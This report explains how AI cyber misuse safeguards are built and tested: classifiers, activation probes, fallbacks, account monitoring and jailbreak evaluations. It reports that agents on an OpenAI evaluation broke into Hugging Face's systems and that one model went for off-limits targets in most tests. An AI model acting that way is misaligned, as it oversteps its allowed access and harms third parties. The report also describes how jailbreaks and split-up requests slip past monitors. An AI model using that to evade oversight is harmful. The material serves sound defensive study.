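# Evaluating the strength of misuse safeguards on AI cyber capabilities

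## Misuse safeguards and the problem of dual-use cyber capability

A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using an AI model to cause harm. Companies that build large AI models use several at once. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, which are either separate AI systems or detectors reading the model's internal activity, to flag dangerous requests and answers. They also monitor accounts for signs of abuse and reserve some abilities for vetted customers. Together, the safeguards on a deployed model make up its safeguard stack. In cybersecurity, the stack is hard to design because it has to prevent criminals from using the model's skill at breaking software while still letting the people who fix software use it.

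### Why attackers and defenders ask for the same things

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something its makers meant to prevent, such as reading another person's files or running commands on their machine. The flaw does no damage until an attacker takes advantage of it with working code, called an exploit. Attacking a well-protected system usually requires several exploits, chained so that each gets past the next barrier. Once the makers learn of the flaw, they can issue a patch that protects anyone who installs it from that exploit. A zero-day exploit uses a vulnerability the makers don't know about, so users have no patch to install.

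Defenders do most of the same work as attackers. A security team looks for vulnerabilities in its own code before others find them, and it often writes an exploit too, because that is the surest way to learn whether a flaw is dangerous. In November 2026, OpenAI gave approved customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for this work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model produced evidence and reproducible tests for 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. Mozilla began fixing them soon after the reports arrived. An attacker who had the same tests before then could have used them to develop attacks on Firefox users. Abilities that serve both attackers and defenders are called dual-use capabilities.

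The wording of a request seldom shows whether an attacker or a defender is asking. For *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote technical questions based on common attack patterns and phrased them as a person would ask an assistant. One concerns searching part of a Linux system for access keys. An attacker who has just broken into a server might ask this, and so might an administrator checking whether the server leaks keys. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, acknowledges that detecting malicious intent in cyber requests is very difficult. A prompt alone contains little information about the factors that the Forum says good screening often depends on: who is acting, what kind of target they have in mind, and whether the task would remove a real bottleneck in an attack.

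The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, draws on two years of AISI's testing and covers models up to October 2025. AISI's testers often found safeguards much easier to get past outside biological misuse than within it. One reason they offer is that a category of misuse with few benign applications is easier to block without disrupting legitimate work. Finding software flaws has many benign applications, so blocking it is more likely to disrupt such work.

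### What the 2026 models can do

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks, sets two cyber thresholds. A model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets (those set up to resist attack) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. It reaches the higher threshold, Critical, if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

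Other companies set their thresholds differently. Amazon's, for example, depends on whether a model gives "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker. Uplift is the ability a model adds beyond what an attacker could already do with other available tools, so a model that repeats a public manual provides roughly none. The Frontier Model Forum points out that nobody has agreed how much uplift is "material" or "significant". OpenAI's Critical threshold avoids that disagreement because it concerns what the model can do without human guidance.

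In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model, Astra. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards and tighter limits on advanced cyber work.

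Sessions led by human experts provide better evidence for the rating than benchmark scores do, because they come much closer to what the threshold describes. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI worried that the material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on that version, though it also discovered and used two zero-day vulnerabilities in the process. In the expert-led sessions, Astra built a complete exploit chain that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host machine. It also got from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

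Irregular, a private security evaluator, was slightly less impressed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved all of the firm's individual tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, where GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 85%, but barely improved on its predecessor at evasion (52% against 51%). Irregular judged that offensive use could pose meaningful risk to real systems. However, it saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, which is in some tension with OpenAI's rating. Part of the difference may be terminological, because the industry has no settled standard for what counts as hardened.

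AISI has since added evidence on the second condition, which concerns whole attacks. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated company network for practising attacks. An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, represented a small and weakly defended network. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 runs that it finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, did so in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The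 fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Two test conditions inflated these results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI still said that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which turned 948 Linux vulnerabilities into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research tools.

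Anthropic reached a similar point some months earlier and responded on 9 June 2026 by releasing Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted defenders. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards on Fable and fewer on Mythos. It rated Mythos 5 as comparable to or somewhat stronger than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it had also completed an industrial control range that no model had passed before. The current pair, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), dates from November and works the same way. AISI's first Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, so they cannot be used to rank the two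 companies' models.

Safeguards probably cannot keep dual-use cyber capabilities from attackers forever. The cost of building a model of any given ability has historically fallen fast, and somebody will eventually build one without safeguards. But safeguards can delay attackers' access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the restricted releases were meant to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models reached malicious actors. A safeguard that fails in its first week gives defenders very little of that time, so the strength of safeguards matters.

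### Three questions that are easy to confuse

GPT-6.2 Astra took over a company network for $50 in the Zero Energy test, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran that test with the model's cyber safeguards disabled. The result therefore does not show that anyone with a subscription can do the same. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the results do not reflect public deployment.

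Zero Energy was a capability evaluation, a type of test that measures what a model can do. Testers usually switch off the safeguards and give the model good tools, because refusals or poor tools would hide the ability they are trying to measure. In one AISI experiment, better tools and instructions raised a model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points with no change to the model, so a capability score can easily be too low.

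It can also lead people to overestimate the danger. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that risk also depends on how often attackers would use an ability and how much harm would follow. Their main example is phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails. Language models write such emails well, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, perhaps because writing the emails was never the hard part. The models they tested are now badly out of date, but their argument doesn't depend on those models. They also asked evaluators to include economic measures, and AISI's dollar figures for Zero Energy are a step in that direction. A great many criminals could afford an intrusion that costs $168 in computing, if they could get past the model's safeguards.

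In a safeguard evaluation, the tester plays a hostile user and measures how much harmful help they can get from the deployed system. The usual tool is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a few similar ones, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested up to October 2025, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Once a universal jailbreak works, the model's score on capability tests is a fair guide to what an attacker can get from it.

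In data from a public attack competition, AISI found almost no relationship between how capable models were and how hard they were to jailbreak. Scores on a standard capability benchmark accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097), so a capability test is a poor substitute for a test of safeguards. Effort spent on building and testing the defences seemed to matter far more.

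Safeguard evaluations differ in which safeguards are on and how hard the tester tries to get past them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, it reported that the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. But nobody in those runs tried to evade the classifiers, so the result describes a user who asks once, plainly, and gives up. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests did include attempts to get past the safeguards, but they measured only the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that they attack the model directly, without the classifiers that surround it in production.

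An example from biology illustrates the point about configurations. SecureBio, an outside tester, received several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, all built on the same model. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the surrounding classifiers rarely refused the requests in one misuse benchmark, while every variant with full production safeguards refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. A customer would have noticed no difference on that benchmark, even though the early version had only one working layer of safeguards and the new one had two.

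What a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm is a question of alignment rather than misuse safeguards, though results for the two are often reported together. After agents working on a cyber evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of a third party, the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built tests with tempting off-limits targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The tests involved no hostile user, so they don't measure how easily a criminal could misuse either model.

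### Who does the testing

AISI, founded in 2023 and part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, evaluates both capabilities and safeguards and has produced much of the public evidence. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024.

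Private red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses, and they work for the developer or under contract to it. The Frontier Model Forum sees an advantage in outside firms because they have tested several companies' models and know how attacks are changing, whereas a developer's own staff know the system better but share the developer's blind spots. Developers also pay outside bounty hunters for the weaknesses they find. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme for Fable 5 spent more than 1,000 hours looking for weaknesses.

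## Which cyber requests should be blocked

Testers can count a safeguard's failures only if the developer has decided which requests it should block. If a model writes a working exploit for a flaw in a web server, the safeguard has failed under OpenAI's default settings, because the company means to refuse such requests. But the safeguard should allow the same answer for a vetted customer who wants to know whether the flaw is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for which cyber requests to block, and their rules differ.

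### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic trains Claude Fable 5's classifiers to sort cyber requests into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use.

Prohibited use includes writing ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until they pay) and sabotaging power or water systems. Anthropic wants to block every such request because the answers would help attackers far more than defenders. Defenders do use some prohibited techniques. For instance, they regularly practise evading security software to check whether their own would detect an intruder. Anthropic still prohibits this, on the grounds that it could do great harm and is common in real attacks.

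High-risk dual use includes exploit development and penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission to find weak points). Security professionals do this work every day, and it is risky because it imitates a real attack. According to Anthropic, the legitimate and harmful cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A prompt seldom shows either, so Fable 5 blocks these requests too. Ordinary users get the same refusal in both categories, but Anthropic presents this second block as temporary, until it has better controls for limiting access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

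Low-risk dual-use work tends towards defence, such as scanning systems that anyone can reach from the internet or finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests. It also blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin, which means blocking some probably harmless requests in order to catch more of the dangerous ones.

Benign use has little or no potential for abuse. It includes fixing known flaws, searching logs for signs of an intruder, and taking malware apart to see how it works. The classifiers are not meant to block any of this, so blocking it is a false positive.

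A test of resistance to misuse should draw its requests from the top two categories, because answering a request in the low-risk category is not a safeguard failure, and blocking one may be deliberate. Testers also need to check that each request is in scope. Anthropic prohibits phishing emails that deliver malware, but its cyber classifiers do not cover stealing from cryptocurrency wallets, or fraud and scams with no malware or other cyber element. Getting Fable 5 to write an ordinary scam email therefore does not test those classifiers. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics.

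Some of the distinctions are also very fine. Reverse-engineering malware is benign and debugging it is prohibited, but a conversation about either could begin with the same file and similar questions.

### The hard case of vulnerability finding

Anthropic lets Fable 5 look for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, but tries to stop it from finding ones they can't. It calls finding the second kind "high-uplift vulnerability finding" and puts it in a separate category, high-risk dual use.

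Anthropic doesn't block all searches for flaws because defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. It describes this as a long-held view in the security community, and one the US government shares. Still, attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or by studying the patch. Anthropic therefore blocks Fable 5 from writing exploits automatically, and also from finding very complex flaws that usually only top experts can find. If many models can find a type of flaw, blocking Fable 5 mostly hurts the people who would have fixed it. If only Fable 5 could find it, a criminal who got past the safeguards would gain an ability they couldn't get elsewhere.

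This boundary moves even if Fable 5 doesn't change. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal, but finding it today gives an attacker nothing because every scanner detects it.

By the same logic, Anthropic should allow more whenever its rivals improve. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) predicted in February that many cyber-capable models would soon be broadly available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's classifiers. Once several of those can find a given kind of flaw, Anthropic no longer has a reason to block requests to find it. If every developer adopted this rule, each new release would loosen the policies of all the others, and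 the industry could end up with quite permissive policies that nobody had chosen.

The right policy is less clear when the rival model has its own safeguards. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general release three months after Fable 5 came out. Astra can find zero-day vulnerabilities in hardened software, but its safeguards are meant to keep ordinary users from much of that ability. Whether it counts as a widely available model that can find them depends on how the rule is read. If the rule refers to raw ability, Astra's release loosened Fable 5's boundary immediately. If it refers to the help an ordinary user can get, the boundary depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards hold, and a public jailbreak of Astra would shift it. The second reading better fits Anthropic's aim of withholding what attackers can't get elsewhere, but the strength of another company's safeguards is hard to measure.

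The rule is also difficult to apply to a single request. A request to find the vulnerabilities in a program reads the same whether the program contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for ten years, and nobody knows which it is until the model has analyzed the program. To test this part of the policy properly, an evaluator would need to try the rival models on a collection of flaws of known difficulty, and repeat the test whenever an important new model came out.

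### Where OpenAI draws the line

According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version of Astra will review code for security problems and patch them, but will refuse more advanced requests, such as creating proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real. OpenAI allows only vetted users to chain exploits together or conduct what it calls "scaled agentic vulnerability research", which roughly means using AI agents to search for flaws in bulk.

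Both companies therefore try to stop ordinary users from getting exploits, but they limit the search for flaws differently. OpenAI's published policy restricts searches by their scale, while Anthropic's restricts them by how hard the flaw is to find. If a programmer asked for one review of their own code and it contained a very hard-to-find flaw, OpenAI's policy would probably allow the model to find it and Anthropic's probably would not. A tester who applied one company's policy to the other's model would record a failure where the safeguard had worked as designed.

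In OpenAI's own tests, Astra with default safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits and 7.4% of requests for help with red-teaming a system. In a configuration prepared for vetted defenders, it completed 92% and 76.9%. The model's ability was the same in both cases, so the gap comes almost entirely from the policy and the safeguards enforcing it. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 5% and 8% with default safeguards. Its default restrictions were already strict, so at least on these two measures, OpenAI did not have to tighten them much when it released a more dangerous model.

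OpenAI can also switch Astra to a more conservative setting for individual accounts it assesses as higher risk. This setting disallows most of the dual-use help Astra would normally give, so a refusal rate for Astra means little unless the tester also reports what kind of account they used. The default restrictions may change too, since OpenAI warned before the release that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended.

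Some activities stay off limits even for vetted users. In February, OpenAI listed stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. Most of that list matches Anthropic's prohibited category, so the two companies disagree mainly about requests that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly benign.

Google and Microsoft set thresholds for models rather than individual requests, according to the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of company frameworks. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives "meaningful uplift" to an attacker of low to medium skill who wants to carry out highly disruptive attacks. A model reaches Google's first cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale. Companies can use these thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but testers can't use them to judge whether a model was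 right to refuse to scan a network.

### Judging requests by their content

Anthropic's categories are mostly lists of activities. Researchers at Irregular, the private evaluator that tested Astra, think a policy should start from something more detailed than topics and should ignore what users say about their purpose. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, support the second point with a comparison. They asked three leading models to copy files that looked like passwords out of a company's cloud storage and then wipe the activity logs. The models refused when an openly malicious introduction came first, but complied with the same request without it. No sensible attacker would include the introduction.

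Their case against topics rests on two requests taken from Lukošiūtė and Swanda. Both ask how to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on Cisco network equipment. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put the two requests in the same class, so a policy based on those catalogues would have to treat them alike. But Windows administrators set programs to start automatically all the time, and antivirus software will probably notice if an intruder does it. On the Cisco equipment, the request is rarer, and the technique takes more expertise and is harder for a defender to detect.

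Linder and colleagues instead rate every request on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater estimates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None to near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | How much harm to expect if the user is hostile | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer demonstrates | Non-expert to an expert with ten or more years' experience |
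| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would make such a request | Extremely rare to extremely common |

Requests involving the same piece of code can differ on the first dimension. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Scanning it for common vulnerabilities contributes minimally, and writing exploits for the vulnerabilities found contributes meaningfully. If the model also finds live targets and runs the exploits against them, it has automated nearly the whole attack.

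The researchers developed these dimensions by looking for counterexamples. Security experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious requests and labelled them, ignoring any stated purpose. They then searched for pairs with the same labels that a reasonable policy might treat differently. When they found one, they added another dimension or revised the existing ones, and they stopped when they could find no more obvious cases.

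A developer estimates an answer's value to an attacker from how much it raises the chance that an attack succeeds and how much damage the attack would do. Contribution and complexity together determine the estimated increase in the chance of success, because a large contribution matters more if the attacker couldn't have managed alone. The estimate of damage comes from offensive risk. Since one answer might serve several kinds of attack, the developer can average over them or use the worst case.

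The value to defenders adds up across everyone who sends similar requests, so a modest benefit that thousands of administrators want every day may be worth more than a large one that hardly anyone needs. The researchers instead judge offensive value one answer at a time, because they think a small number of capable attackers cause most of the harm.

The ratings don't determine a policy by themselves. Linder and colleagues give three example policies, the strictest of which allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. They admit that this policy would block a lot of useful work. For example, it would block a request to review a domain name server's settings and suggest better protection, because a mistake there carries medium risk. The other two policies would allow that request. Only the most permissive would also allow a request to switch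 off security alerts for traffic to one range of addresses outside business hours. The right choice depends on how much risk a company will tolerate, but companies can use the ratings to identify where they disagree.

Experts sometimes disagreed about the ratings, especially about how often honest users make a given request, which they tended to judge based on where they had worked. The researchers used only human raters and leave open how to produce the labels automatically, which a developer with millions of users would have to do.

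Rating requests one at a time also misses attacks that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces. Linder and colleagues point to GTG-1002, an espionage campaign disclosed by Anthropic in 2025 and run largely through an AI model. Individual requests in such a campaign can score low for contribution even though together they supply decisive parts of the attack. A content-based policy therefore needs some way to assess a user's requests together.

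The problem is greater with agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), from the security company Gray Swan and Carnegie Mellon University, argue that existing cyber benchmarks for agents mostly measure how well an agent attacks and neglect when it should refuse. Their framework sets out criteria for refusal, categories of task that warrant it, and a method for testing whether agents refuse reliably, both in ordinary use and when someone is trying to get past the refusal. Writing the policy and the test together makes it much easier to tell what counts as a failure.

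### Authorisation

An obvious objection to judging requests by content is that content doesn't reveal whether the system's owner has given permission, which is what separates a penetration test from a crime. OpenAI applies this distinction in its rules for vetted users, which define cyber abuse to include dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond what the authorisation covers.

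Safeguards that ignore authorisation have already hindered defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack commands. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish incident response from misuse, so they blocked the requests. Knowing that the requests came from the victims would have helped, but a closer reading of the commands might not have, because they came from a real attack.

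Despite this objection, stated intent is still a poor basis for deciding which requests to block. A user's claim to have permission isn't evidence of it, since a criminal can write the same sentence. The claim may even make models more likely to refuse an honest user. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues used 2,390 examples from a student cyber defence competition and found that models refused more often when users explicitly said they had authority to do the task.

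The two positions are more compatible than they look. Linder and colleagues reject stated intent as a criterion, but they accept that authorisation matters. They suggest giving verified users more permissive rules, and using their five dimensions to decide what each level of verification should unlock. The content of a request would then determine the policy for unverified users, and evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check, could relax it. This approach seems right, and it is close to what OpenAI already does.

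An identity check establishes who someone is, but not whether they are authorised to test a particular system. A security consultant with a verified account may have permission to attack a client's network but not another company's. OpenAI allows vetted users to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Its threat model for Astra includes trusted users who go beyond their approved scope and criminals who take over a trusted user's account.

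## How refusals, classifiers and monitoring limit misuse

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks an AI coding agent to find an unreported flaw in a company's file server, write an exploit for it and copy the files out. Anthropic and OpenAI both use several safeguards against such a request. The model may refuse. If it doesn't, a classifier may flag the request or stop the answer partway through. If the classifiers fail too, the AI company may notice the account later, from a pattern across its conversations or from stored records. Anthropic calls this approach "defense in depth" and accepts that each mechanism is imperfect.

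### Refusal by the model

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests and rewarding responses that decline or give only safe help. These requests include attempted jailbreaks, so that the model learns to recognise disguised harmful requests. Developers also have to train an agent's actions, because an agent can do damage without writing anything objectionable. OpenAI has therefore added practice environments modelled on real cyber traffic, where the model learns to avoid dangerous actions as well as dangerous answers.

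Refusals by the model itself add almost no delay or computation, since no second system has to run. The model can also see the whole conversation, including any files it has opened. But the attacker is talking directly to the system that makes the decision. A jailbreak changes how the model interprets a request, and a model that has accepted the wrong interpretation will often keep helping. Fixing this weakness properly requires retraining the model, which is slow.

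### Turning a written policy into a classifier

A classifier is a separate system that adds a second check to the model's own refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes Anthropic's method for building one. The researchers started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Their main test case was chemical weapons, so the list had to separate ordinary chemistry from help with making a weapon. A language model then wrote large numbers of sample requests and answers for each category, and produced variants in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers trained the classifiers on these labelled examples. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones, because a classifier trained only on chemical weapons content may flag all chemistry as harmful. When the policy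 changes, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

The 2025 system had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. The second scored the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway through. In automated tests, the two classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%, a large increase for a company serving millions of people.

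Classifiers that judge requests and answers separately can miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, that judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Running this classifier on everything would take too much computing, so they first used a much lighter detector and sent on only what it flagged. The combined system used about a fortieth of the computing that the full classifier would have needed alone, and it refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

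Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers follow the same design. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company started with harmful cyber exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then had automated attackers generate more attacks, added those to the training data, and repeated the process. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because it thinks those would make widespread abuse possible.

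A developer can also replace a classifier without changing the main model. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The low-compute detector in Fable 5's system is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of text. Activations are large arrays of numbers that the model computes as it processes a conversation, and they encode its interpretation of the words so far. The probe is trained to recognise patterns in these numbers, such as those that tend to appear when the model is working on an exploit. Because the model computes its activations anyway, running the probe takes very little extra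 compute.

Anthropic runs its probe on all of Fable 5's traffic. When the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines it, and the two results together determine whether to block it. The hypothetical user who wants to steal data from a file server would have to evade the probe or, failing that, get the classifier to label the work harmless.

OpenAI introduced a similar method in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that, in higher-risk settings, run while the model is writing. If they detect that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user during a separate check, after which the answer either resumes or ends. Most people never experience the delay, because it only affects answers that look suspicious.

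OpenAI also uses classifiers in a two-stage monitor that covers all conversations. Fast classifiers, some reading text and some reading activations, first check whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or dangerous biology. If any of them flags it, the conversation goes to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a model that determines which part of the company's written list of threats the answer falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. The reasoner can weigh ambiguous cases, which a topic detector can't, but running it on every conversation would be slow and expensive.

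Putting two stages in sequence saves money and reduces false positives, but it also lets some harmful requests through. If the first stage flags 90% of them and the second confirms 90% of those, the pair stops only 81%. The second stage can't catch anything the first let through, so developers have good reason to set the first stage to flag generously.

Probes also take work to maintain, because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI trains and tunes a new set for each model that uses them, and the smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, has none. Anthropic had the same problem when it wanted the public to attack a copy of Fable 5's safeguards on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It could reuse the text classifier but had to train a new probe.

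### Handing the request to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request, the developer has to decide what the user gets. Fable 5 usually uses a fallback, where a less capable model answers instead. At launch, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and told the user which model had replied. Programmers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason by default, but they can opt in to automatic fallback. OpenAI's fallback for GPT-5.6 is manual, so users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex can choose whether to retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

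A false positive is much less annoying when it triggers a fallback rather than a refusal, since the user still gets an answer from a good model. Anthropic also uses fallbacks for biology, chemistry and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities, and reports that over 95% of sessions involve no fallback.

A fallback model's value as a safeguard depends on how much weaker it is than the restricted model. In one of Anthropic's tests, on writing exploits for known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and its fallback, Opus 4.8, in 8.8%. An attacker whom the classifier catches therefore loses most of that ability. The gap will probably close over time. If each new fallback model is as strong as last year's restricted one, the developer will have to rely on the fallback model's own safeguards or decide that the world's defences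 have improved enough.

### Harmful work in harmless pieces

Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, an exploit-writing test that Astra later solved completely. They took an average of 27 turns to do so, even though nobody was hiding the purpose of the work. The early turns of such a task can look much like ordinary programming, and someone hiding the purpose can make the later turns look ordinary too.

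Stealing files from a server can involve listing the machines on a network, checking which software they run, and writing a script to copy files to another computer. Administrators do all of these things every day. A classifier that judges one message at a time has to block these requests for everyone or allow them for everyone, including the thief, because the message doesn't contain the information needed to tell a thief from an administrator.

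Evidence that a user is an attacker can accumulate over several messages. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are ten times as likely as honest users to make each of four particular requests. After one such request, the chance that the user is an attacker is still only about 0.1%, which is too low to justify blocking them. If the four requests are otherwise unrelated, the chance after all four is about 50%. That is a strong case for intervening, but a monitor that assesses each request separately would miss it.

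Real attacks, including the GTG-1002 espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, have this structure. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that criminal groups and hacktivists now run similar campaigns. For Astra, OpenAI assumes that a user may combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools, so a monitor that reads one whole conversation may see only part of the attack.

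### Watching accounts and conversations over time

GPT-5.6 came with automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. For Astra, OpenAI widened the context its monitors use for accounts it considers high-risk. It probably limits the wider context to this minority of accounts partly because of cost, since a monitor that rereads weeks of a user's work must process far more text than one that reads only the latest message.

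An account that crosses a risk threshold goes to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can be enough to cross the threshold. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, apply the stricter refusal behaviour it has trained into Astra, invite the user to apply for trusted access, remove the most sensitive abilities, or ban the account. It admits that such enforcement is "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field. A security researcher banned by mistake could lose the tool they work with, rather than the single answer they would lose to a mistaken block.

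The developer also has to know which requests belong together. Many people use these models through another company's product, so thousands of them may share one business account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier for each end user so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else, but the identifier is optional. Some programs also send each request without linking it to the previous one. OpenAI acknowledges that one of Astra's monitors can't assemble those requests into a complete sequence or automatically pause the conversation. Companies also can't see what a user has asked a competitor's model.

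That monitor looks for unauthorised actions by the model rather than for hostile users, but either kind of monitor can run alongside the agent or hold up each step. This one runs alongside, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but a harmful action may happen before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says the company applied the monitor to all tool-using work by outside customers "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

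### Going back over stored traffic

Reviewing past conversations can't stop the first theft, but it can reveal campaigns that are still running and jailbreaks that the company didn't know about. There are too many conversations for any company to have people read them all, and running a strong classifier over all of them is expensive.

Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic reduce the computation that monitoring requires by having the model assess its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety, and Claude records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The conversation is already in the computer's working memory, so the assessment takes only a few extra words of output. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of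 the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

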